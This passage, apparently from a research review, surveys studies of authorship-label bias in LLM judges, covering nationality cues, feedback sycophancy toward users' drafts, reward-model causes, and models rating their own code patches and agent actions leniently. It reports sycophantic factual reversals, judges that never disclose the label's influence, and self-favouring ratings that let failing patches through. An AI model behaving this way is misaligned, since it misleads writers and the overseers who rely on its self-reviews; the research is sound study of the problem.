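The mixed label had little effect on the stories' scores for beauty and excitement, so the mere mention of AI does not lower them. The models seem to have reacted to the absence of a human author. The item about prizes is harder to interpret as bias. Human critics may well be less willing to give a prize to a machine's story, which would make a lower answer a reasonable prediction but would not justify a lower score for beauty.

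The label made little difference when Rospocher and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about specific content, such as whether a story contained violence. Answers to those questions depend less on taste, but they also hide small changes of opinion. A larger weakness is that the study used only three stories. Hundreds of repeated runs give a precise average for those stories but can't show whether other stories would give the same result.

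Human and AI labels do not always matter this much. Germani and Spitale tested four models on contested topics. Compared with no label, attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Average agreement was already above 90% without labels, so it had little room to rise. Nahar and colleagues found that labels changed people's ratings of logical fallacies but hardly changed the models', the opposite of what Haverals and Martin found. The tasks may explain the difference, since rating an argument's logic depends less on taste than choosing between two literary imitations.

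However, one of Queneau's exercises can be checked against a rule, and the label had a large effect there too. The exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation contains none, while GPT-4's version contains nine. The models preferred GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when the label was true, but in 23 of 36 when the label credited it to a human. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33, against 12 of 31 under the true label). Language models are known to be bad at tasks involving individual letters, so the models may have relied on the label because they could not check the rule. GPT-4o mini praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the letter throughout.

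### What the judge expects the author to think

Germani and Spitale found that nationality had the largest effects. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed with the same statements 6.18 points less when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" than when it named no source. On international relations, its agreement dropped by 24.43 points and Grok 2's by 14.22.

DeepSeek's drop varied across the three topics in that group. Agreement fell by 23.19 points for the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.17 points for the war in Gaza. If the topics count equally, the average drop for Taiwan's sovereignty must have been about 51 points. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich press release about the study, reports a drop of "up to 75 percent" for topics such as Taiwan, presumably for the most affected statements.

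DeepSeek agreed 85% with a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty when the author was described as "a person", and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. Germani and Spitale argue that the models marked the statements down for departing from what such authors would be expected to believe, not out of hostility towards them.

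A self label can trigger the same process. Grok 2 had written two similar statements supporting Taiwan's independence, and DeepSeek's agreement with them was 50% when the prompt gave no source. When the prompt attributed such a statement to DeepSeek itself, its agreement fell to 0%, and its response criticized the position for contradicting the One-China policy. On the origin of COVID-19, by contrast, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% for statements attributed to itself and about 95% for statements attributed to the other models. A self label may therefore cue the opinions that the model is supposed to hold, which would lower some scores and raise others.

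### Attention and stated reasons

Sun and colleagues looked for signs of the label inside six open-weight models. Language models use numerical weights, called attention, to set how much each piece of the text contributes to a given step. When the models rated an answer, the label received more attention per token (roughly, per word) than the answer did, and a human label received more than an AI label. Eye tracking showed a comparable pattern in people, who looked at the label more often when it credited a human and at the answer more often when it credited an AI.

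It is tempting to conclude that the models relied on the label because they attended to it. But the meaningless tag often attracted the most attention of all, and trust scores did not fall as they did under the AI label. Attention therefore can't be a direct measure of influence, and Sun and colleagues describe it only as a correlate. Their second measure, entropy, is more informative about meaning:

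$$H=-\sum_{y=1}^{5}p(y)\log p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the score $y$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one score and highest when it spreads it evenly over all five. It was generally highest under the AI label and about the same for the human label and the meaningless tag. The word "AI" seems to have made the models less certain of their ratings as well as less favourable.

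Asking the judge for its reasons is a more practical approach. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two texts and briefly justify the choice. The models judged 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The prompt attributed each text to a human author, an LLM or an unknown source, and in one part of the experiment to a human expert. The researchers swapped the two labels in every pair and measured how much more often the judge chose the first text when it had the better label.

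| Comparison | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 points | – | – | – |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human over LLM | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| LLM over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges rank the sources in the order expert, human, LLM, unknown. The expert's place at the top is the least certain part of this ranking, because they tried the "expert" label with only one model and one kind of text, and never compared it directly with "human". The preference for "LLM" over "unknown" amounts to four or five verdicts in every hundred. They give no significance tests for it, but it points the same way in all four cases. If the preference is real, an experimenter can't get a blind baseline by writing "unknown source" in the prompt, because that phrase would itself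 lower the judge's opinion of the text.

The judges never mentioned who had written the text when giving their reasons. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with six judges and found the same ranking. Those judges mentioned the source in no more than about 2% of their reasons. The brevity of the reasons does not alone explain the omission, because when the label gave a date instead of an author, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57% of its reasons for choosing between factual answers, and Gemma 3 27B did so in 46%. DeepSeek's remarks about Chinese authors also show that a judge may mention the source when it can base an argument on it.

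In Haverals and Martin's second study, the reasons changed along with the labels. They compared 5,846 pairs of explanations in which one judge discussed the same two passages, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The judge changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs. In 96% of those cases, at least one criterion that had favoured one passage under the true labels favoured the other under the swapped ones. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented vocabulary in Queneau's science-fiction version when it was labelled as Queneau's, and called it excessive when it was labelled as AI-written.

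The models gave these explanations after choosing, so the explanations can be expected to fit the choice and are poor evidence of what caused it. A judge that justifies a high score for "its own" draft by praising the structure could give the same explanation whether it was responding to the draft itself or found the structure good because of the label.

### People judging their own arguments

People can be stricter with an argument when they think someone else made it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve reasoning problems and give an argument for each answer. The participants then assessed what they took to be other people's arguments, one of which was secretly their own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument.

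They were also more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong. Believing that the argument was someone else's therefore made them harsher and also better at telling good arguments from bad ones. This finding is stronger than a change in an average score, and it was possible only because the problems had right answers.

Changing the stated author may not account for all the rejections. Some people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway, and the analysis leaves out those who recognised their own argument, who may have thought about it most. Still, the label "someone else" has an advantage over the labels in most model experiments because it refers to another ordinary participant rather than a brand name, a famous writer or a machine.

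### Reading a self label

Any label with good or bad associations can change a score, sometimes by as much as a self label does. Rospocher and colleagues' models rated stories 0.42 points more beautiful on a seven-point scale when the stories were labelled as written by a human rather than an AI. The anonymous labels "your own" and "another language model" produced a difference of 0.43, also on a seven-point scale. The tasks and models differ, so the match is a coincidence, but it means we can't tell from the size of an effect whether ownership caused it.

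Telling a model that it wrote a text implies that an AI wrote it, which on most of this evidence should lower the score. But this label may also suggest a competent author, which should raise the score. A small or absent effect could therefore be the net result of two larger, opposing effects.

The remedy is to compare the self label with another label that has the same associations. For a model's name, the natural comparison is how other judges react to that name, but this works only if their scores have enough room to move. When Gemini's name appeared on its posts, its own votes for them fell by 34 points. The other judges' votes fell far less, but they had given those posts so few votes to begin with that theirs could not have fallen as far. Another way is to change the judge's stated identity, which leaves the name's reputation unchanged.

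## Drafts that the user claims to have written

The claim "I wrote this poem" doesn't mention AI or a particular model, so the reputations that complicate other labels are less likely to affect the judgement. But it also implies that the author is in the conversation and will read the answer, and people often soften their criticism in that situation. A model shows feedback sycophancy when it gives more favourable feedback because the user seems to have written the text or to like it.

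### The experiment that defined feedback sycophancy

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tested five assistants that were current in 2023: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The mathematical solutions came from MATH, a standard set of problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 300 arguments in forms such as news articles and business reports, with instructions to hide a particular logical error in each. Every assistant except Llama 2 wrote 100 poems in the manner of characters such as "a hobbyist teen poet", so each of those four had written a quarter of the collection. The arguments and poems that the user claimed to have written therefore came from language models.

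The researchers compared each assistant's baseline feedback with its feedback when the user added a sentence saying that they liked the text, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 chose the more positive comment without seeing the text, so it could judge how favourable the comments sounded but not whether the text deserved them.

The assistants often gave more positive feedback when the user claimed they liked the text or had written it, and more negative feedback when the user disliked it. This happened with mathematical solutions as well as poems and arguments, so the effect isn't limited to matters of taste.

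In one example, Claude 2 commented on an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all the visible colours. When the user said they liked the argument, Claude 2 called it strong and its main premise accurate. When the user said they disliked it, Claude 2 called the premise flawed and denied that sunlight is a true mix of visible wavelengths. Claude 2 therefore changed its factual claims as well as its tone. However, the user made no claim about who wrote the argument, so the example only shows the effect of saying they liked or disliked it.

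### Turning comments into a number

Feedback positivity is the share of texts for which the comment becomes more positive than the baseline after the user adds a given sentence. For a sentence $c$ and $n$ texts,

$$P(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{comment}_i(c)\text{ is more positive than baseline}_i\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. The feedback sycophancy metric is the difference between two of these shares, averaged over the kinds of text:

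$$S=\text{mean over kinds of text of }\bigl[P(\text{user favours the text})-P(\text{user disfavours it})\bigr].$$

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked Starling-LM, a small open model, for feedback on 200 poems. Its comments were more positive than the baseline for 70% of the poems when the user liked them, and for 7% when the user disliked them. The difference is 63 percentage points. It would be about zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and 100 for one that followed it completely.

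If the added sentence had no influence, the new comment would be the more positive one about 50% of the time, because a model's comments vary from one run to the next. Starling-LM's 70% is 20 points above this and its 7% is 43 points below, so the user's dislike influenced the feedback about twice as much as the user's approval did. The baseline comments may already have been kind, which would leave less room for extra praise than for extra criticism.

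Feedback positivity measures how often comments change, not how much. If "I wrote the poem" only added one friendly adjective to every comment, feedback positivity could still reach 100%. The "best post" votes described earlier had the same weakness.

The comparisons are also somewhat noisy. In a check on 20 poems, Papadatos and Freedman found that GPT-4 changed its verdict in 17.5% of cases when they swapped the order of the two comments. When they asked it to reason step by step first, this rose to 27.5%. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

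### Writing a text and liking it

Sharma and colleagues counted "I really like" and "I wrote" as signs that the user favours the text, and "I really dislike" and "I did not write" as signs that the user does not. Only "I wrote" and "I did not write" are authorship labels. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, and reported the results for each of the four sentences separately. GPT-4o compared each pair of comments in both orders.

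They ran the test once with no special instructions and three times with different system prompts. The "objective" prompt told the model to put accuracy before agreement. The "soft" prompt told it to affirm the user first and raise concerns gently, and the "hard" prompt told it never to say that the user was wrong. The first four rows of this table give feedback positivity in per cent. The last two rows give the difference between the two sentences' results.

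| Added sentence | No special prompt | Objective | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7 | 65.2 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| "I wrote" | 79.5 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| "I did not write" | 45.6 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 37.6 |
| Difference for liking | 92.5 | 58.1 | 90.8 | 89.3 |
| Difference for authorship | 33.9 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 43.2 |

With no special prompt, the difference for authorship was a little over a third of the difference for liking. Their average, 63 points, describes neither well. Claims of authorship did affect the feedback, but much less than the results for liking would suggest.

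Most of the authorship effect comes from "I wrote", which scores 79.5%, or 29.5 points above the neutral 50%. "I did not write" scores 45.6%, only 4.4 points below neutral. These percentages exclude ties, so if GPT-4o judged many pairs equally positive, claiming authorship could have made far fewer than 79.5% of the comments more positive.

One explanation for this pattern is that the model responds to the user's attitude, and authorship is only a clue to that attitude. Someone who shares their own poem probably likes it or hopes that others will, so "I wrote" works like a weaker form of "I really like". A user who did not write the poem might have any opinion of it, so "I did not write" has little effect. If a user says "I wrote this and I really dislike it", a model that follows the user's attitude should give harsher feedback than the baseline, while one that spares authors because they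 are authors should still give kind feedback.

The objective prompt halved the difference that claimed authorship made. It also removed about two thirds of the excess praise for texts that the user liked, but only about a tenth of the excess criticism of texts that the user disliked. Telling a model to be rigorous may make it more willing to criticise a text without making it disregard the user's own criticism.

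Surprisingly, the soft and hard prompts barely changed the result for "I wrote". This may be because Naveed and Fain compared each version of the model with its own unlabelled feedback. A model that flatters everyone will praise a draft even when the user hasn't claimed it, so claiming it can't increase the praise much. A model can therefore have low feedback positivity without being candid.

An apparently neutral baseline may contain flattery. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer at a neutral level of sycophancy, but their LLM judge still rated the answers as leaning towards sycophancy.

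### The user or someone else

A user who says "I did not write the essay" does not say who did. The model might favour the user in particular, or it might judge anyone's work kindly. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to present the same draft as the user's, as someone else's and with no stated author.

Syco-bench, a benchmark of how much models flatter and defer to users, includes an Attribution Bias test, which measures how much more a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user instead of someone else. The other three tests measure whether the model sides with the user against a friend, whether it copies the user's position, and whether it plays along with delusions. Models differed substantially on every test, but a model's result on one test was generally a poor predictor of its results on the others. According to the benchmark's page, the tests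 may capture separate aspects of sycophancy, or some may not measure it well.

The weak correlations matter here because most research on sycophancy concerns opinions and factual answers, and a model that drops a correct answer under pressure may not be especially generous towards the user's essay. Naveed and Fain found a similar mismatch in GPT-5.4-mini, which was most likely to give up correct answers under the hard prompt, yet its feedback positivity for liked texts was slightly lower than with no special prompt.

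*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested opinions rather than drafts. It compared a first-person opinion from a user who claims advanced expertise with the same opinion attributed to a third person, such as a professor of computer science. The first-person version produced more sycophancy, according to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026).

*When Truth Is Overridden* also reports that the user's claimed level of expertise had a negligible effect. If models agreed with users because the users seemed well informed, they should have agreed more with experts than with beginners. The result therefore fits the idea that models accommodate the person asking more closely than the idea that they defer to the author's reputation. It may not carry over to drafts, though, because a factual question has a correct answer that the model could perhaps produce without the user's opinion, and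 a request for comments on a poem does not.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompts with matched content but different wording. The models showed almost no sycophancy when the user asked a question instead of stating a view. This suggests that "Is this argument sound?" may get a more candid answer than "I wrote this sound argument", although AISI did not test drafts. AISI also compared "I believe" with "the user believes", but both phrases refer to the user, so the comparison can't show how a model treats other people's work.

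*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* attributes a proposed answer to a wider range of sources, including a novice friend, an expert friend, an expert the user does not know, a written source and an AI. Essays or code could carry the same labels. Comparing a friend's draft with the user's own would show whether the model treats the user differently, and comparing the friend's draft with a stranger's would show whether a personal connection is enough to change the model's judgement.

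### Verdict, tone and choice of faults

A claim of authorship can change the model's verdict on the draft, the tone of its comments, or which faults it mentions. Suppose that a model reads an unlabelled essay and answers that the conclusion does not follow from the evidence and that the second paragraph is repetitive. After the user claims the essay, the model might respond in any of these ways:

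- It praises the choice of topic, then makes the same two criticisms. Only the tone has changed.
- It praises the topic and mentions the repetition, but not the faulty conclusion. The author no longer learns about the main problem.
- It calls the essay persuasive. The verdict has changed.

GPT-4 would probably judge each of these to be more positive than the original comment. Feedback positivity therefore doesn't distinguish an opening compliment from a false assessment, and the 79.5% for "I wrote" could in principle be due entirely to compliments.

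Other measures have a similar weakness. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote people's replies to make them more receptive, for instance by first showing that the writer had listened. The rewrites scored higher on "social sycophancy", mainly because almost all of them counted as validating or more positive. A polite disagreement could therefore raise the score without giving in to the user. But the rewrites were also less direct and more accepting of the user's framing, which can affect what a reader learns as well as how the reply sounds.

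Feedback can also change in content without changing much in tone. Bohacek and colleagues rewrote answers in three steps towards more sycophancy and three steps towards less. An LLM judge's sycophancy ratings followed these steps closely, with a rank correlation of 0.887, where 1 would be a perfect match. Politeness, hedging and positive wording changed only modestly. A user who watches for gushing language could therefore miss deferential feedback written in a measured tone.

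The arguments from the 2023 experiment would allow a more direct test. GPT-3.5 Turbo was told to insert a named error in each argument, so researchers could confirm that the error is present and then count how often the feedback points it out. If "I wrote" made the comments warmer but left this count unchanged, the change would mainly be in tone. If the count fell, authors would be getting less information about their own work. Asking for a numerical score for the argument would show separately whether the model's overall judgement had changed.

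### When gentler feedback is appropriate

It makes sense to write differently for a draft's author and for an editor. The author usually wants to improve the draft, so a reply can explain which parts already work and should be kept, and suggest changes in a useful order. An editor may only need to decide whether to accept the draft, and a verdict with the main reason for it may be enough.

*Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) gives some evidence for a softer approach. Writers received critical feedback with or without an AI-written summary that put it in positive terms. Those who got the summary felt better and reported more competence and autonomy in making revisions, whether the overall evaluation was high or low. This benefit did not depend on hiding faults, because the writers still received the criticism. But participants became less confident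 in their writing ability after the criticism, with or without the summary.

Soft feedback can also be unhelpful. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), software engineers found reviews from an LLM less emotionally taxing than reviews from colleagues. But one engineer lost interest in feedback that favoured affirmation over criticism he could act on. Another said that in a code review "you kind of just want to know, where's it going wrong?" These are individual reactions, but they show that authors do not all want the same amount of praise.

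Leaving out some faults may also be reasonable. A teacher who marks every weakness in a beginner's story may help less than one who picks the two that matter most. The standard of judgement can differ too, since a poem might be good for a first attempt but not good enough to publish. A higher verdict is honest if the reply makes the standard clear.

These arguments justify much less than they may seem to. A model can't infer the author's experience from "I wrote this", so it has no reason to assume a beginner or lower the standard. A reason to focus on the most important faults also doesn't justify choosing the least painful ones. A softer reply is still accurate if the author can tell from it how good the draft is and what most needs fixing. If the model judges an unsound argument to be sound only because the user claims to have written it, the assessment is distorted, however considerate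 the wording.

The distortion is hard for users to notice because they normally see only the feedback the model gives after they claim the draft as their own. They can ask again in a new conversation without claiming it, but the feedback will also vary by chance.

### Why training may reward agreeable feedback

The usual explanation for sycophancy starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to predict those choices, then train the assistant to produce responses that this model scores highly. If people tend to choose agreeable responses, the preference model can learn to score them highly and the assistant can learn to give them.

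Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence at each stage. They took 15,000 human choices from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then fitted a model of the form

$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Bigr).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature matters, and $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response people chose.

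The effect was modest, however. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, or from 50% to roughly 56% when the responses were otherwise equal. People also favoured truthful responses. Training on this data could therefore encourage both agreement and qualities that sometimes conflict with it, such as truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, writing different replies to a user who believed each one. The model scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time, but this comparison is not entirely fair, because the agreeable replies were elaborate and the corrections gave no details. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored it higher, although for the hardest misconceptions it still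 scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They did not hold the misconceptions and had no internet access, so they may have erred more because persuasive falsehoods are hard to spot than because agreement is pleasant to hear. An author's pride might strengthen the preference for praise, but the experiment did not test this because the crowdworkers were not judging criticism of their own writing.

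Feedback sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but it was already present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the one the preference model scores highest is selected. Increasing N, which optimises the responses more strongly for the preference model's score, reduced two other kinds of sycophancy, which concern a user's factual beliefs and mistaken attributions of poems. Stronger optimisation therefore doesn't increase every kind of sycophancy.

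Papadatos and Freedman found that how sycophantic feedback becomes also depends on the reward model. They generated up to 32 comments on each poem with OpenChat-3.5, an open model, and used a reward model to select the best. As the number of comments increased, the difference between feedback on liked and disliked poems grew with UltraRM but clearly shrank with Starling-RM. This suggests that not every reward model favours sycophantic feedback.

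They suggest two reasons for the contrast. Starling-RM was trained only on choices made by AI, while some of UltraRM's data came from people, so Starling-RM may have picked up less of the human preference for agreement. But the model that made those choices was prone to sycophancy, which weakens this explanation. Starling-RM is also smaller, with 7 billion parameters against 13 billion, and may not have been able to learn the preference. Since the two models differ in both respects, the experiment can't distinguish between these reasons.

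Selecting among finished comments with Starling-RM reduced sycophancy, but training a model against it apparently did not. Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat-3.5 trained by reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than the original on 100 poems, though the increase may be noise.

Papadatos and Freedman also changed the reward directly. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to give each response a sycophancy score $S$. They then replaced the original reward $R$ with

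$$\hat R=R-\lambda S,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Selecting comments by this new reward reduced the difference between feedback on liked and disliked poems with both reward models. Preference training therefore need not produce agreeable feedback if developers can identify it and penalise it. Since the users in these tests only liked or disliked the poems, it remains unclear whether the penalty would also remove the extra praise for authors.

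### What writers do with the feedback

All these measures rely on automated judgements of the feedback. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for measuring sycophancy and found that none measured how people perceived the model's behaviour. They argue that researchers who do not measure this should use a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias". A comment that GPT-4 classes as more positive might strike the draft's author as flattery, as ordinary politeness or as no different.

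Naveed and Fain studied what writers do with feedback from GPT-5.4-mini under the four conditions described above. They randomly assigned each of 198 people in the United States to one condition. Each person wrote two emails without help, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, then revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol graded every first and final draft from 0 to 5, without being told the condition or whether the draft was first or final.

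| Version of the model | Average gain in score | Average words added |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.337 | 14.65 |
| No special prompt | 0.285 | 8.88 |
| Soft | 0.316 | 6.69 |
| Hard | 0.239 | 8.78 |

The emails improved in every group. People who used the objective version added about eight more words than those who used the soft version, a statistically significant difference. But the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between the groups once Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first drafts.

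Sycophantic feedback could still be harmful. The average gain was only 0.296 points, and the confidence interval for the difference between the soft version and the model with no special prompt ran from −0.120 to 0.203, so the data would fit an effect as large as two thirds of the average gain. The emails were also fairly easy, and 64% of the participants described their English writing as advanced. A flattering reviewer might do more damage to a long argument whose main flaw the writer can't see.

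The instructions for the writing task may have narrowed the differences further. All four versions received the same additional prompt, which told the model to help participants improve their drafts and allowed it to point out unclear wording, grammatical problems and missing requirements. So even the hard version could criticise, despite its general instruction to please. Because the participants had written the emails themselves and every version of the model had this information, the study compares styles of feedback, not the effect of an authorship label.

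In a separate study by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions and rated the conversations on five-point scales. They gave the objective version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard version. The objective version also got 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the model with no special prompt. The additional flattery in the soft and hard versions did not significantly raise any of these ratings above those of the model with no special prompt.

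People might react to criticism of their writing in the same way, but these ratings concern conversations about opinions. The ratings also don't show that people dislike accuracy, because the objective prompt told the model both to push back and to skip unnecessary praise. Participants may have disliked its manner more than its judgements, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Testing a version that gives the objective model's assessment in the soft model's tone would help separate them.

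### The user's claim and the self label

A claim by the user and a label such as "your own selection" can both make a judgement more favourable. Chae and colleagues measured an effect of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale for the self label. The effect of a user's claim is measured by feedback positivity, which is a share of comments, so we can't say which effect is larger. The important difference between the experiments is that the answer goes to the draft's stated author when the user claims the draft, but to someone else when the prompt says that the judge wrote it.

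Accommodation of the user therefore explains leniency toward the user's drafts more easily than leniency toward drafts labelled as the model's own. A user who says "you wrote this" has shown no attachment to the draft, and praise for it would not obviously please them. But the tendency to avoid criticising a participant in the conversation, mentioned earlier, could produce leniency under both labels.

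An experimenter could separate the effects of authorship and readership by varying them independently. One user might write "I wrote this, but your report will go only to my editor", and another "My colleague wrote this and will read your comments". If the model is kinder whenever the author will read its comments, the audience is affecting its response. If it is still kind about the user's draft when the user will never see the report, sparing the author's feelings can't be the whole explanation. An experimenter could test the self label in the same way, by telling the judge that the supposed author, a model, will receive the comments in another conversation.

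## Rating a draft in the model's own earlier turn

Coding assistants are often asked to check a patch (a proposed change to a program) that they have just written. The patch is in the assistant's own earlier turn, so its authorship is implied. In March 2026, Khullar and colleagues compared this implicit attribution with explicit attribution in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They found that placing a text in the model's own turn changed its ratings much more than stating that the model wrote it, mainly when the model had written the text.

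### Three formats for one patch

Their correctness test uses SWE-bench, a collection of problems reported in real open-source software. Each problem comes with tests that a patch either passes or fails, so the ratings have a standard to meet. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that an older model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve, because a judge's mistakes only show up if some of the patches are wrong. The judge rates each patch from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (fully correct) in one of three formats:

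- In the baseline format, the user opens a new conversation, pastes in "a proposed code patch" and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the patch stands in an assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate "the above patch".
- In the same-turn format, the user asks the model to write a patch and rate it, and the model does both in a single response.

The same-turn request includes the phrase "your patch", which explicitly labels the model as the author. The previous-turn request has no such label, so if the effect appeared only in the same-turn format, that phrase might be the cause.

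Khullar and colleagues also varied who had actually written the patch. An on-policy patch comes from the judge itself, and an off-policy patch from another model or a person. An experimenter can insert either kind as a prefill in the previous-turn format, and nothing else in the transcript shows which it is. A judge that relies only on the patch's position in the transcript should therefore treat both kinds alike.

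Even the on-policy tests only approximate real use. The transcripts leave out the private reasoning that some models produce before writing a patch, so the judge rates its own patch without that reasoning. Khullar and colleagues suspect that this makes the measured effect smaller than it would be in a working agent.

### Telling passing patches from failing ones

To measure how well the ratings identify good patches, they used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half:

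$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(r_{\text{pass}}>r_{\text{fail}})+\tfrac12\Pr(r_{\text{pass}}=r_{\text{fail}}).$$

A judge that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always rates passing patches higher scores 1.

| Format | Judge's own patches | Off-policy comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.99 | – |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the baseline format, the judge ranked a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 pair in 100. For its own patches, this rose to 8 in 100 in the previous-turn format and 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

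The AUROC falls only if the format raises the ratings of some patches more than others. If the judge added two points to every patch, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, although more failing patches would get past a fixed pass mark. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose mainly for incorrect patches and less for correct ones.

Part of this difference may come from the scale. A correct patch that already has a 9 can gain only one point, whereas an incorrect patch with a 3 can gain seven, so a judge with the same bias toward both would still inflate the incorrect ones more. Whatever the cause, this makes the ratings less useful to a developer who relies on their order to decide what to merge. But the result doesn't show that the model is more biased toward its own patches when they are wrong.

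The baseline AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high for a judge that reads a patch without running it. When Khullar and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that almost all of the other judges gave GPT-5's patches, if anything, lower average scores than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The reader asked whether the judges were just rating poorly. A judge could separate one model's good and bad patches well and still compare different models badly, but the two results are in some tension, and it would be unwise to expect such a high AUROC on other code.

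### The judge's own patches and other models' patches

The off-policy values of 0.99 suggest that the implicit formats do little harm when the judge did not write the patch. However, the paper is inconsistent about which model was the on-policy judge. According to the figure caption, GPT-5 rated its own code on-policy and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code off-policy. According to the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge in both cases.

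If the caption is right, different judges rated the same patches, and Claude Sonnet 4 may just be less sensitive to the format than GPT-5. If the text is right, the same judge rated different patches, and GPT-5's errors may be easier to spot than Claude's. The same-turn off-policy value is also puzzling because, according to another passage, the paper presents no such results. With reasoning models, a ready-made patch can't be inserted into the same turn.

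Comparing many pairs of models avoids relying on any one judge. Let $B(j,g)$ be the average rise in judge $j$'s ratings of generator $g$'s patches when the patches move from the baseline to the previous-turn format. If only position mattered, $B(j,g)$ would be about the same for every generator, but if authorship mattered too, it would stand out where $j=g$. Khullar and colleagues found the largest rises where $j=g$, when each model judged its own work. They found the same pattern in ratings of how harmful short stories about ethical dilemmas were.

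They use this result to rule out the possibility that the baseline prompt is simply worded more harshly. Harsher wording should lower the baseline ratings of all patches, so the gap between formats should remain when another model wrote the patch, but it often disappears.

Khullar and colleagues found that judges showed little leniency towards their own patches in the baseline format, even though a judge might favour its own patches for their familiar style or shared assumptions. In the 2×2 design from the opening section, these judges are closest to the one that gives a bonus only when the label and the actual source agree. With explicit labels, Chae and colleagues found no such dependence on the actual source.

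According to an appendix, the experimenters told the judge in the cross-model tests that a different model had generated the output. If they did so in the previous-turn format, this interpretation could change, because the cross-model cases would differ from the same-model cases in both the real source and the stated source. The bias might then disappear because the prompt attributes the patch to another model, without the judge recognising who wrote it. The appendix does not fully match the methods section, which describes only inserting the patch.

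Khullar and colleagues report similar leniency when models rated the security of code and the risk of actions they had taken as agents. The risk ratings occasionally dropped from near the top of the scale to zero.

When the researchers varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the security of code, the bias showed no consistent change, though it weakened in some cases with longer reasoning. They suggest that the extra text may make the conversation less like one the model would have produced by itself. If so, the weaker bias would not come from more careful thought.

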